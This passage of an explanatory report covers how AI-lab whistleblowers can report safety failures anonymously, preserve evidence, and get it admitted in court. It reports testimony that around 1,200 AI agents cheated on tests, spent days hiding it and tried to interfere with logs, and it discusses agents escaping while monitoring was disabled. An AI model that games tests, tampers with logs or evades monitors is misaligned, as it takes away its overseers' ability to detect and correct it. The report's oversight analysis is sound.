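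The engineer may also worry about who reads the report, because the rule that keeps a disclosure from accused officers and directors does not cover accused managers below that rank. She could instead call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. The hotline keeps a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so investigators can call her back.

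### Anonymous tips through a lawyer

The SEC's *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) require an anonymous tipster who wants an award to act through a lawyer. She fills in the tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer. He checks her identity and the form, then submits the information in his own name. The SEC can send him questions, and he can pass on her answers.

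There are two points in the procedure at which the SEC can learn her name:

- **If staff suspect a deliberate lie.** The lawyer must hand over the signed form within seven days of a request. The tipster has to agree to this in advance and cannot withdraw her consent.
- **If she claims an award.** Awards are available only when penalties exceed $1 million. She has 90 days from the SEC's notice of the case to file a claim, which must give her name, and the SEC verifies her identity before it pays.

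A court case can also reveal the reporter's name earlier, because the confidentiality rule, reproduced on FindLaw, has an exception for defendants entitled to the information.

Reporting through a lawyer is probably the best of the anonymous arrangements for later cooperation. The lawyer knows who the reporter is, stays in touch with her for years, and keeps her signed and dated account on file. If investigators need a witness, they can discuss terms with the lawyer before the reporter decides whether to come forward.

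The engineer could similarly have a lawyer write to California's Attorney General. Her anonymity would not be fully secure, because courts protect what a client tells her lawyer but often do not treat her name as privileged. She would also have to pay the lawyer. Lawyers take SEC cases partly because they can share an award, and a report about monitoring may never produce one.

### Information escrow

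A reporter may be willing to give her name only if someone else does too. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that a victim of sexual harassment deposit a sealed complaint with a trusted intermediary, who releases it only if someone else deposits a complaint about the same person. Neither complainant knows, when she deposits her complaint, whether it is the first.

The design never releases a complaint on its own, so the accused cannot dismiss a lone accuser as a liar or a crank. Investigators also have less reason to suspect that the second person copied the first, because the first complaint was still sealed when the second person filed. The deposit also preserves an account made soon after the events, which could include a sworn statement or a video interview.

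Ayres and Unkovic simulated the effect of an escrow on universities. They assumed 10% of victims would complain directly without an escrow, and 20% of the others would do so after seeing another complaint. They also assumed that with an escrow, 5% of the direct complainants and 15% of the silent victims would use it, and that two matching deposits would trigger release. They got these figures by informally asking professors and students, so the results show how the mechanism behaves under plausible guesses and do not measure a real scheme.

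| Simulated case | Chance of investigation without escrow | Chance with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Average harasser | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Harasser with one victim | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Harasser with four victims | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average harasser, if 70% of victims would complain directly | 94.6% | 93.8% |

The escrow helps when most victims would otherwise stay silent, but does harm when it attracts people who would have complained anyway. Even when most victims would have stayed silent, the gain disappears once about 30% of the people who would have complained directly use the escrow instead. About 74% of deposited complaints are never matched, or 97% if release requires three complaints instead of two.

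Callisto, a nonprofit, brought the idea to American colleges in 2015. A student could save a dated account of an assault and have it sent to the college only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto later changed the process, and after a match a lawyer now contacts each student separately and the student decides what to do.

Psst, a nonprofit, offers something similar to workers in technology and government. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that it has five employees and a network of outside lawyers. Workers deposit information in an online safe and can tag it with the organisation, department and type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand to find matches. If they find one, a lawyer opens the deposits to confirm it, then discusses legal options with each person who agreed to be contacted. The depositors never learn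 each other's names, and Psst takes nothing further without their consent.

Psst wants to automate the matching. Jennifer Gibson, its co-founder, told TIME the aim was that even she wouldn't see a deposit unless it had a match. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has designed tools for this. The lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes a system that checks that a depositor works at the company while collecting no more about her than necessary, and keeps her report encrypted until enough others arrive about the same company and subject.

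The main benefit of a match for an investigator is having a second person to ask. If OpenAI had dismissed one of two matched depositors, the other might still have had access to the dashboard and been able to explain the first one's notes. The lawyers could also reach both. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes that Psst's safe does not accept document dumps, so an employee who wants to preserve a large set of logs must talk to a lawyer first.

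The wait is much more dangerous in AI safety than one would expect from the harassment model. Suppose the engineer deposits her account of the disabled monitor in March and a colleague deposits his in August. For five months, nobody who could fix the monitoring hears about it, and agents could escape in that time. If she was the only person who noticed, her report might never come out. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors complain directly at any time, and anyone who sees an immediate danger should do so.

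A sealed report also doesn't show what executives knew. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the July breach emailed top executives, who replied. If they had used an escrow instead, California might eventually have had two matching accounts of the problem, but those accounts wouldn't have shown that the company's leaders had heard about it in time.

### How often do anonymous reports lead anywhere?

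The best evidence comes from ordinary company hotlines. NAVEX, which runs them for thousands of employers, publishes annual comparisons of its customers' cases. It has repeatedly found that employers substantiate a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, by very roughly ten percentage points. Most people who report anonymously never return to the system to check for questions.

The silence probably causes some of the gap, but these employees chose whether to give their names, and people may choose anonymity when their evidence is weaker or the person they accuse is more powerful. "Substantiated" also means that the employer's own investigators agreed with the report, and they may try less hard when nobody is waiting for an answer. Most of the cases concern personnel disputes and misconduct, where the finding may depend on one person's account. An anonymous report that names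 a particular test and log file should be easier to confirm.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 aviation safety reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. These figures don't measure whether anonymous reporters can still answer investigators' questions. Reports that led to no alert were not necessarily wrong, since many described known problems or became useful only when combined with others. NASA does not investigate whether each report is true.

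Callisto has said that students who visited its website were several times more likely than others to report an assault to their college. That is weak evidence that the escrow increases reporting, because students who look up a reporting service are already thinking about reporting.

No frontier developer appears to have published how many anonymous safety reports it receives or confirms. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The statute does not require separate figures for anonymous and named reports, though these would be worth having.

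### Working out who wrote it

Removing a reporter's name does little to hide their identity if only a few people could have known the facts. Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff, eight of whom can see the monitoring dashboard, and three of those eight were working on the night of the test. A report that mentions the dashboard and the date could have come from only those three. If one of them had already complained to her manager, as the engineer did in an internal channel, the company will probably guess correctly who wrote it.

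Answering questions can make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. Each answer gives the investigator more detail, and if that detail reaches the company, it can rule out another possible author. Investigators can reduce the risk by asking the company for more records than they need, such as a month of logs from every test. This takes more time, and they also have to avoid quoting the report's most telling sentence in a letter to the company's lawyers.

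Documents can also expose a reporter, because a file may exist in only a few copies or the company may have a record of who opened it. An AI company has unusually good tools for finding patterns in those records. Zuckerman Law's *Anonymous Whistleblowing* advises tipsters to weigh a document's value as evidence against the risk of exposure, and to point out on the SEC's form which documents could identify them. Psst tells depositors to avoid work devices and networks, and warns that a workplace app on a personal phone may let the employer watch what they do.

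SB 53's internal channel is only for covered employees. If the company asks reporters to log in to confirm that they qualify, it may learn their names, but without any check, anyone can use the channel. ASML's approach to verifying insiders could help, but even a perfect proof that a reporter belongs to a team of three would narrow the suspects to those three people.

### Mistaken and malicious reports

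An honest reporter can easily be wrong about a complicated system. An engineer might see an empty dashboard and conclude that monitoring is off, when the company has sent the alerts somewhere else. Investigators could settle this by asking the reporter one question through an anonymous mailbox. Without a reply, they may pursue a failure that never happened or accept a false denial from the company.

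Deliberate lies are harder to deal with, since an anonymous liar has less to lose. When the SEC (2010) proposed its whistleblower rules, it said the perjury declaration and the lawyer's identity check would deter false submissions. The SEC can also bar someone from the programme after three frivolous tips. These measures also deter honest people, particularly those who cannot find a lawyer.

A lone false report does no harm while it stays sealed in escrow, but two colleagues can agree on a false story and deposit it separately. Ayres and Unkovic suggest checking whether the accusers had any connection. That works better for students who attended a college years apart than for engineers on the same team, who have probably discussed what they saw. A company could also deposit an invented report to learn whether a real one was waiting. Screening depositors to confirm they are insiders would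 not stop this, because the company's own security staff would pass. A lawyer who reads both reports before telling either depositor anything has a better chance of spotting the invented one.

Ayres and Unkovic also worry that the accused may unfairly have to answer a detailed old account from memory. They suggest letting people who expect an accusation deposit their own version. A company can rely on its logs instead, if it has kept them. But while a report sits in escrow, the company may have no reason to expect an investigation and may routinely delete the records that would have shown whether the reporter was right.

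## Which evidence holds up without the reporter's word?

System logs and internal messages hold up best when the reporter is unavailable, because a technician can vouch for the logs and a recipient can vouch for the messages. The reporter's private notes and memory hold up worst. The company controls most of the strong evidence, so somebody has to preserve it and investigators have to know what to ask for.

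### Seven kinds of evidence

The table starts with the material that depends least on the reporter.

| Material | Who controls it | How it gets lost | Who else can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | The company, sometimes a cloud provider | Routine deletion, tampering | Engineers who run the logging system, forensic technicians |
| Internal messages | The company, or phone owners for private apps | Deletion timers, closed accounts | Senders, recipients, IT administrators |
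| Company filings | The company and the agency that receives them | Rarely lost, but often secret | The agency's records staff, the official who filed |
| Evaluators' findings | The evaluator, though the company may redact them | Redactions, notes left on company devices | The evaluator's staff |
| Copied documents | The reporter, her lawyer or a regulator | A court order to return them, a lost phone | Whoever wrote or keeps the original |
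| Personal notes | The reporter | Loss, disposal | Anyone who saw them at the time |
| Memory | The reporter | Time, illness, death | Colleagues who saw the same events |

The order does not establish accuracy. A log can be wrong, and in AI cases the system under investigation may have tampered with it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony about the Hugging Face breach by METR's president, Chris Painter. He said some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, cheated on their tests, and then spent days hiding it, partly by trying to interfere with logs. Investigators should therefore compare OpenAI's logs with records the agents could not reach, such as a cloud provider's.

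Evaluators' findings have a different weakness. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's team spent only six days on site at OpenAI after the breach and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR's report doesn't depend on any OpenAI employee's word, but a court would still want the logs behind it.

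### Hashes and timestamps

Suppose the engineer writes a page of notes on the evening of the test. Eighteen months later, the company's lawyer suggests that she invented them after her dismissal. She can rebut this if she hashed the file and obtained a trusted timestamp at the time.

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. If you add a full stop to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. No one has published a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

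The engineer would use it like this:

1. She saves her notes and calculates the hash. Say it begins 4b91.
2. She sends the hash, without the notes, to a timestamping service. The service adds the time, 9:12 p.m. on 3 March, and signs the hash and time together with its digital key.
3. She gives her lawyer the notes and the signed timestamp.
4. Eighteen months later, an expert recalculates the hash. If all 64 characters match, nobody has changed the file since 9:12 p.m. on 3 March.

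This doesn't show that the notes are true or who wrote them. She could have been mistaken or lying on 3 March, and she could have timestamped several versions and kept the most convenient one.

She could also write down the hash of a company log without copying the log. If the state later obtains the log, it can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it. A mismatch alone would prove little, because exporting the same data again with a different heading would change the hash.

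### A certificate in place of a witness

Someone still has to tell the court that a log is genuine. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) describes how awkward this used to be. At Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, prosecutors wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page, but the judge would admit it only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it.

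Since December 2017, two federal rules have let a signed certificate authenticate electronic records in place of a live witness. Evidence Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system whose process produces an accurate result. Joseph gives the example of a security system's entry and exit records. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which a technician typically verifies by comparing hashes. A qualified person signs the certificate, and the side that wants to use the record gives the other side written notice and a chance to inspect it. If the other side has no real dispute about authenticity, no witness has to testify about it. The other side needs credible grounds to allege tampering, not just the possibility of it.

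A technician could therefore certify the alert log from the engineer's test, and a forensic examiner could certify a copy of her laptop. Neither would need her. But a certificate cannot do everything a witness can:

- It does not prove what people wrote. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), an appeals court accepted that Facebook's records could show which accounts exchanged messages and when. The content needed other support, and so did the claim that the defendant was behind an account called "Billy Button".
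- It does not remove a hearsay objection to a human statement inside the record.
- It should not interpret the result. If the log shows a monitor's status as "2", someone who knows the system has to explain what 2 means.

A careful technician might refuse to certify that an AI developer's logging system was accurate during a week when agents were trying to interfere with it.

California's case against OpenAI is in state court, where these federal rules do not apply. The state's evidence code lets a custodian vouch for subpoenaed business records by affidavit. Under the code, courts also presume that a printout accurately represents the computer data unless someone offers evidence that it doesn't.

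### Preservation and deletion

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant records. Its lawyers normally issue a legal hold, an instruction to staff to keep certain files and turn off automatic deletion. The reporter's lawyer or a regulator can prompt a hold by sending a preservation letter. A company that has received one can hardly claim that it didn't expect a dispute, even though the letter isn't a court order. The engineer's letter should name the test, the dates, the monitoring system, the chat channels and her work laptop, which IT might otherwise wipe for the next employee.

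In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) governs sanctions for lost electronic records. It applies only if a party had a duty to keep the records, failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. Suppose the company deletes monitoring logs after 30 days:

| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The log expired before anyone expected a dispute | No sanction |
| It expired after the letter, but a cloud provider has a copy | No sanction under this rule, since the parties can replace it |
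| It expired after the letter because IT forgot to stop the deletion | If the loss hurts her case, a remedy no greater than necessary, such as letting jurors hear about it |
| Managers let it expire to keep it from her | The judge may tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company |

The harshest sanctions require proof of intent. Allman (2024) treats that requirement as a guard against overreacting to negligence. It also means that a company with careless habits may face little penalty for losing damaging records, unless an email shows that someone destroyed them on purpose. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

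Judges sometimes infer intent from deletion timers. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the defendants turned on automatic deletion in Signal a day after they learned of a federal investigation, and the judge drew an adverse inference. In Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google, Google employees' chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. The judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won.

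A reporter who plans to sue has the same duty to preserve evidence. If her messages keep disappearing after she has hired a lawyer, the company can ask the judge to sanction her. Even if the judge refuses, she has lost messages that might have supported her account. A reporter who uses disappearing messages, as the OpenAI researchers did on Signal, should turn off the timer as soon as a dispute looks likely.

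### May a reporter take documents?

A reporter who expects the company to delete a file may want to copy it first. American courts give her no general right to do so, and they look closely at what she took and why.

Kathy Niswander worked for Cincinnati Insurance and had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay for women. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them claim files that contained policyholders' private information. The files had nothing to do with pay, but she wanted to use them to jog her memory about retaliation. The company dismissed her, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour.

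Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, copied more than 1,800 pages for her sex discrimination case. The company dismissed her after her lawyer questioned a witness about a copied performance review of the man it had promoted over her. In 2010 New Jersey's Supreme Court reinstated the jury's verdict for her. The court held that the law protected the lawyer's use of the review, but did not give employees general permission to take files.

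The two courts used similar tests. Both ask:

- how the employee got the document, since coming across it at work looks better than searching an office for it
- whom she gave it to
- what it contains, and how that compares with its value to her case
- what the company's confidentiality policy says
- why she copied it or handed it over
- whether she could have preserved the evidence in another way, for example by describing the document to her lawyer

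Another factor in *Niswander* is whether the reporter was answering a formal request for documents in a lawsuit. *Quinlan* adds the disruption to the business and the purpose of the law she was relying on.

Neither decision binds courts in California. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers the state considered a whistleblower who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files. The court said that even if public policy sometimes excused such copying, it would not excuse it on that scale. To use such an exception, she would have had to explain why she needed those particular documents.

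An engineer who copies one log she saw in the course of her work, and gives it only to her lawyer, has a reasonable argument under all three decisions. If she downloads a whole archive or opens executives' folders, she probably loses that argument. She should never take the company's communications with its lawyers, however relevant they look.

A reporter is usually safer writing down the file's name, location, date and author and taking that list to a lawyer than copying the file. The lawyer can send a preservation letter, and the Attorney General can demand the file itself. If the file contains trade secrets, she can also describe it in confidence to an official under the federal immunity for reporting suspected violations. But this approach relies on the company to keep the file. The case for making a copy is strongest when she has specific reasons to think somebody is about to destroy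 it, and she should get legal advice that same day if she can. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is more generous, since it shields reporters from liability for acquiring information unless acquiring it was itself a crime.

### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in 2021, largely by photographing her screen. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC and gave redacted copies to Congress. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents that September, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October.

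Facebook mostly disputed the meaning of the documents Haugen disclosed and did little to challenge their authenticity. It published two of the slide decks itself, with notes, so nobody needed her to vouch for those.

Haugen's documents soon led to proceedings that did not depend on her. In November 2021, Ohio's attorney general sued on behalf of a state pension fund, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. Within days, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court. By then the states could demand original files from the company, whose employees could authenticate them. Her copies were probably most valuable as a guide to what to request.

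Interpreting the documents was harder. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues, and that some of its research had involved only about 40 teenagers. The researchers who designed the studies could settle that dispute, but a certificate can't. Haugen was less well placed than the researchers because, as she told senators, she had not worked directly on child safety. She was more useful on subjects she knew from her own work, such as how Facebook ranked posts and how few people it assigned to some safety problems.

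An engineer who reports a disabled monitor has an advantage because she can explain her own system. If she is no longer available, investigators should look for the colleague who wrote the document before someone who only read it.

### Incident filings

A company's own incident filing does not depend on the reporter, and the agency keeps a dated copy that the company cannot quietly rewrite.

SB 53 exempts developers' reports to Cal OES from public records requests, but lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. Before sharing a report, both must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The statute also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

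The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also asks for the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, so a European filing may contain much more than a Californian one. Signatories agree to keep their records for at least five years. EU authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

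A company's filing can corroborate a reporter's account even if she says nothing more. Suppose the engineer warned her manager on 3 March, and the company's filing says it discovered the problem on 10 April. The Attorney General can compare the two dates and ask what happened in between. The engineer can't make this comparison herself because she has no right to see the filing.

Companies write these filings, usually with lawyers, and may not name the people involved. SB 53's definition of an incident doesn't cover a colleague switching off a monitor, so the absence of a filing is weak evidence that nothing happened. Internal use is particularly uncertain because OpenAI's governance framework for both laws applies its risk assessment process to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal use.

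### What Apollo may publish about its conversations at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company can hear things that don't appear in any filing. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the systems that control them, and whether anyone could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning.

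OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists employee discussions and attestation among the programme's protocols. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a manager cut short a safety test to meet a release date. If Apollo finds the test log and the manager's instruction, it can publish the finding. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refuses, the public learns that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how much that matters to Apollo's conclusions.

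Such a rule makes sense because employees misremember events and repeat rumours, and six people cannot check every remark they hear. The rule pushes them to look for records. An attestation is also better evidence than an unnamed employee's remark, because the company has vouched for the fact and the statement remains usable after the employee has left. A false attestation could support a claim that OpenAI had misled the public. OpenAI may also let more people talk to Apollo if their casual comments cannot appear in a published report.

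Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more open than those of an earlier pilot at the company. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in the earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Company review can also be fairly harmless. METR (2025) describes removing a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request without changing its conclusions.

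The rule works badly for facts that leave few records, such as why a manager made a decision or what an executive knew. Employees are most useful on these questions, but OpenAI can often keep their answers out of the report by declining to attest. Independent proof depends on records that OpenAI also controls, and the evaluators have no access to its internal Slack.

Asking for an attestation can also expose the employee, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. Apollo can discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees, and formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). OpenAI could therefore often work out who had spoken. After the October dismissals, some employees will probably tell Apollo only what OpenAI would confirm anyway.

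How much the rule matters depends on how many records Apollo can see, which is already in dispute. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had narrowed the whole assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that this access covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access.

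Another evaluator's terms suggest a partial remedy. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises a public account of what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. It will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo could publish the general subject of each attestation that OpenAI declines and give the committee the details, as long as this did not identify the employee. The committee is still part of OpenAI, but its members would at least know what management had refused to confirm.

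The attestation rule is reasonable for technical findings that Apollo can check against logs, but much harder to defend for claims about what managers knew. It restricts only what Apollo publishes. The Attorney General could still subpoena Apollo's notes or question the employee, but only if he knew the employee had talked to Apollo. An employee with something serious to report should therefore also tell the Attorney General directly.

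## Will a court admit a report if its author does not testify?

A civil court will often admit a report that the author wrote while employed if the other side uses it against the employer. An interview the author gave after being dismissed is much harder to admit, and in a criminal trial the judge may have to exclude it however reliable it looks. A court that won't accept a report as proof that a safeguard failed may still accept it as proof that the company was warned.

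### The hearsay rule

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* bar hearsay from federal court unless a rule or statute allows it. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it says. If the engineer wrote, "Monitoring was off during Tuesday's test," her message is hearsay when a lawyer uses it to prove that monitoring was off.

*Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) includes notes from the committee that drafted the federal rules, which explain why. A witness may misperceive an event, misremember it, or describe it badly or dishonestly. Courts try to expose these faults by making witnesses take an oath, appear in person and submit to cross-examination. The company's lawyer would want to ask the engineer which dashboard she looked at and whether she knew that alerts sometimes went to another team, but the lawyer can't cross-examine a message.

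The drafters considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay on its merits, but decided this would make rulings too hard to predict. They kept a general ban with a long list of exceptions, and acknowledged the criticism that such a scheme is bulky and fails to separate good hearsay from bad. Whether a court admits a safety report therefore depends heavily on who wrote it, when, and which side wants to use it.

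### Proof that the company had a warning

A statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. If a party offers it just to show that somebody made it, the hearsay ban does not apply, because the author's accuracy doesn't matter. The engineer's message can therefore prove that her manager had a warning on 3 March, even if she never testifies.

A California appeals court used this reasoning in *Doe v. Brightstar Residential* (2022), which *Struggling with Evidence* (Simons, Watt and colleagues, 2023) summarises. A resident of a home for disabled people sued the home after a handyman was charged with sexually assaulting her. Staff had told police about his earlier behaviour. The court accepted their statements as evidence that the home had notice of the danger, but not as proof of what he had done.

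The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) states that a statement offered to show a person's state of mind is relevant only if that person heard it. A warning posted in a channel that no manager opened therefore proves little about what managers knew. A reply, a read receipt or a meeting note can show that a manager saw it.

The judge can also tell jurors to use the message only as proof of the warning. The state would then need the alert log or another witness to show that monitoring was off. This limit often weakens the case only slightly. In California's suit against OpenAI, for example, the two employees' emails could prove the warning, and technical records could prove the failure.

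Orders and questions usually avoid the hearsay rule too. If a manager wrote, "Leave the monitor off until Friday," he was giving an instruction, which can't be true or false.

### An employee's statement against the employer

The best federal route for using a report as proof of the failure itself is Rule 801(d)(2)(D). It has four requirements:

1. The author was an employee or agent of the party now facing the statement.
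2. The statement concerned a matter within the scope of that job.
3. The author made it while the job lasted.
4. The other side is offering it against the employer.

The employee did not need permission to make the statement. vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a lorry driver who hits a car and says he should not have been drinking. Many older decisions excluded such a remark from a case against the employer because the driver had no authority to speak for the company. The drafters of the federal rule thought this lost valuable evidence, since few companies authorize employees to make damaging statements.

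The rule doesn't require the employee to be unavailable, and its drafters did not require first-hand knowledge or any sign that the statement is trustworthy. They reasoned that in an adversarial system a party should have to answer for what its own side says. This helps a regulator that has an internal message, but it also means office gossip can qualify as easily as a careful report.

The rule's limits matter more for whistleblowers. If a software engineer hears that the company misled its investors and writes a message about it, the subject may be outside her job, in which case the rule wouldn't cover the message. The message can't be the only proof of what her job was, so investigators should get her contract or job description. The company cannot use the rule to introduce its own employees' reassuring messages. The engineer's message may also be inadmissible against a manager who is sued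 personally, because she worked for the company and not for him.

A company can also adopt someone else's statement. If an executive answered the engineer, "Yes, we know, but we can't delay the release," the executive has accepted her account as true, and a court can admit both messages. Silence sometimes counts as acceptance, if a person would naturally have denied the accusation had it been false. Executives ignore so many messages that silence in a busy channel is probably weak evidence of agreement.

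### Business records and reports written for a lawsuit

Rule 803(6) lets either side use routine business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of regular activity, and making such records must have been a regular practice. A custodian's testimony or a written certificate can establish these facts. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

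An incident-tracker entry that engineers must complete after every test fits the business-records exception well, but a one-off chat message usually doesn't. If staff normally record every approved shutdown of the monitor, a related rule allows a missing entry to be used as evidence that nobody approved one.

The classic limit comes from *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train driver's statement about an accident. His train had hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts in 1940. Two days later, he gave a signed statement to a railway official and a representative of the state's utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railway tried to use the statement in its own defence. The Court reasoned that even if a company routinely recorded employees' versions of accidents, the main use of such reports was "in litigating, not in railroading".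 If they were admissible, the Court said, any company could manufacture favourable evidence by setting up a regular system for recording them.

Courts now look mainly at whether a report is trustworthy. Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports* says that even a routine accident report is suspect when its author expects a dispute, and quotes the lower court's description of such reports as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A legal duty to report can help get a report admitted. Dignan's *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business* discusses a 1962 appeal about a report that had to accompany an injured seaman's claim for government compensation. Two of the three judges thought it admissible, for different reasons.

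*Palmer* is often more of a problem for the company than for the reporter. Suppose a company reviews an escape by its AI agents and concludes that its safeguards worked. If the company offers the review in its own defence, the state can object that lawyers shaped it for the coming lawsuit. But the state can use damaging passages from the same review against the company, because they are the company's own statements.

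A California appeals court has also stopped a company from using a briefed representative to fill gaps in its evidence. In *Ramirez v. Avon Products* (2023), a woman blamed asbestos in talcum powder for her cancer. Avon relied on a designated company witness, but the court held that researching the subject did not give the witness the personal knowledge an ordinary witness needs. It also rejected memos of telephone calls between employees, because Avon had not shown that staff made such memos in the ordinary course of business. An AI developer could face the same objection if the executive it sent to testify that monitoring was on had only read the files.

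### Official findings

Under Rule 803(8), a party can use public records to prove what an office did and what its officials observed under a legal duty to report. In a civil case, a party can also use them to prove the factual findings of a legally authorised investigation. The other side can object that the record is untrustworthy, for example because the investigators were biased or lacked relevant skill.

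Filing a report with the state does not turn it into an official finding. A Cal OES receipt can show that the office received the engineer's report on 20 March, but not that monitoring was off, because the official who stamped the form never saw the dashboard. vLex's *§ 33.12 Public Records* explains that the official who supplied the information must have had first-hand knowledge.

A finished investigation is much more useful as evidence. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled admissible a Navy investigator's conclusion that pilot error had probably caused a training crash. It held that findings may include opinions and conclusions if they rest on a factual investigation and satisfy the trustworthiness test. If a federal agency interviewed the engineer, examined the logs and concluded that the developer had disabled monitoring, a civil court might admit that conclusion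 without hearing from her, but it would not automatically admit her interview.

### The residual exception

Rule 807 lets a court admit hearsay that fits no other exception. The party offering the statement must show that it has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and that it proves the point better than any other evidence the party could get through reasonable efforts. The party must also give notice that includes the author's name, which rules out a wholly anonymous report.

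Since 2019, Rule 807 has required judges to consider corroboration. Under the committee's note, which the Colorado Judicial Branch reproduces, corroboration is relevant but not decisive, and judges should consider how strong it is. Lawyers must also consider the ordinary hearsay exceptions before turning to Rule 807.

Evidence that helps meet one of the exception's two main requirements can make the other harder to meet. If the logs fully confirm the engineer's account, the state can use the logs and has little need for her statement. If nothing confirms her account, a judge may not trust it. The exception is most useful when records confirm most of what she said but only she noticed one further detail. If she is alive and can be subpoenaed, the judge will probably ask why the state has not called her.

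### Hearsay within hearsay

Reports often repeat what other people said. Suppose the engineer wrote, "Sam told me he switched the monitor off because Priya asked him to." That sentence has three layers: Priya's request to Sam, Sam's account to the engineer, and the engineer's message. Under Rule 805, each layer that is hearsay needs its own exception.

In a federal civil case against the company, the court might admit this sentence. Priya's request was an instruction, and if Sam and the engineer were both employees writing or talking about their work, Rule 801(d)(2)(D) covers them. If Sam had already left the company when he told the engineer, the rule would not cover his statement. If he worked for an outside evaluator, the state would have to show that he was also the developer's agent.

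In *Brightstar*, the court applied the same analysis to a police report. The home's owner had told an officer that the handyman had a history of harassing female employees, and the officer wrote this in the report. The court admitted both layers, the owner's words as a party's own statement and the report as an official record.

The hearsay rule may not cover messages between AI agents, because the federal definition of hearsay includes only a person's statements. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The concern is then whether the output is reliable. The committee has drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that would count as expert opinion if a human gave it. The rule would normally require an expert to explain how the system works, but in May 2026 the committee held the draft back for more study. Such a rule could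 affect AI-written summaries of logs, like those METR relied on at OpenAI. It would matter less for an agent's message used only to show that the agent sent it.

### California's narrower rule

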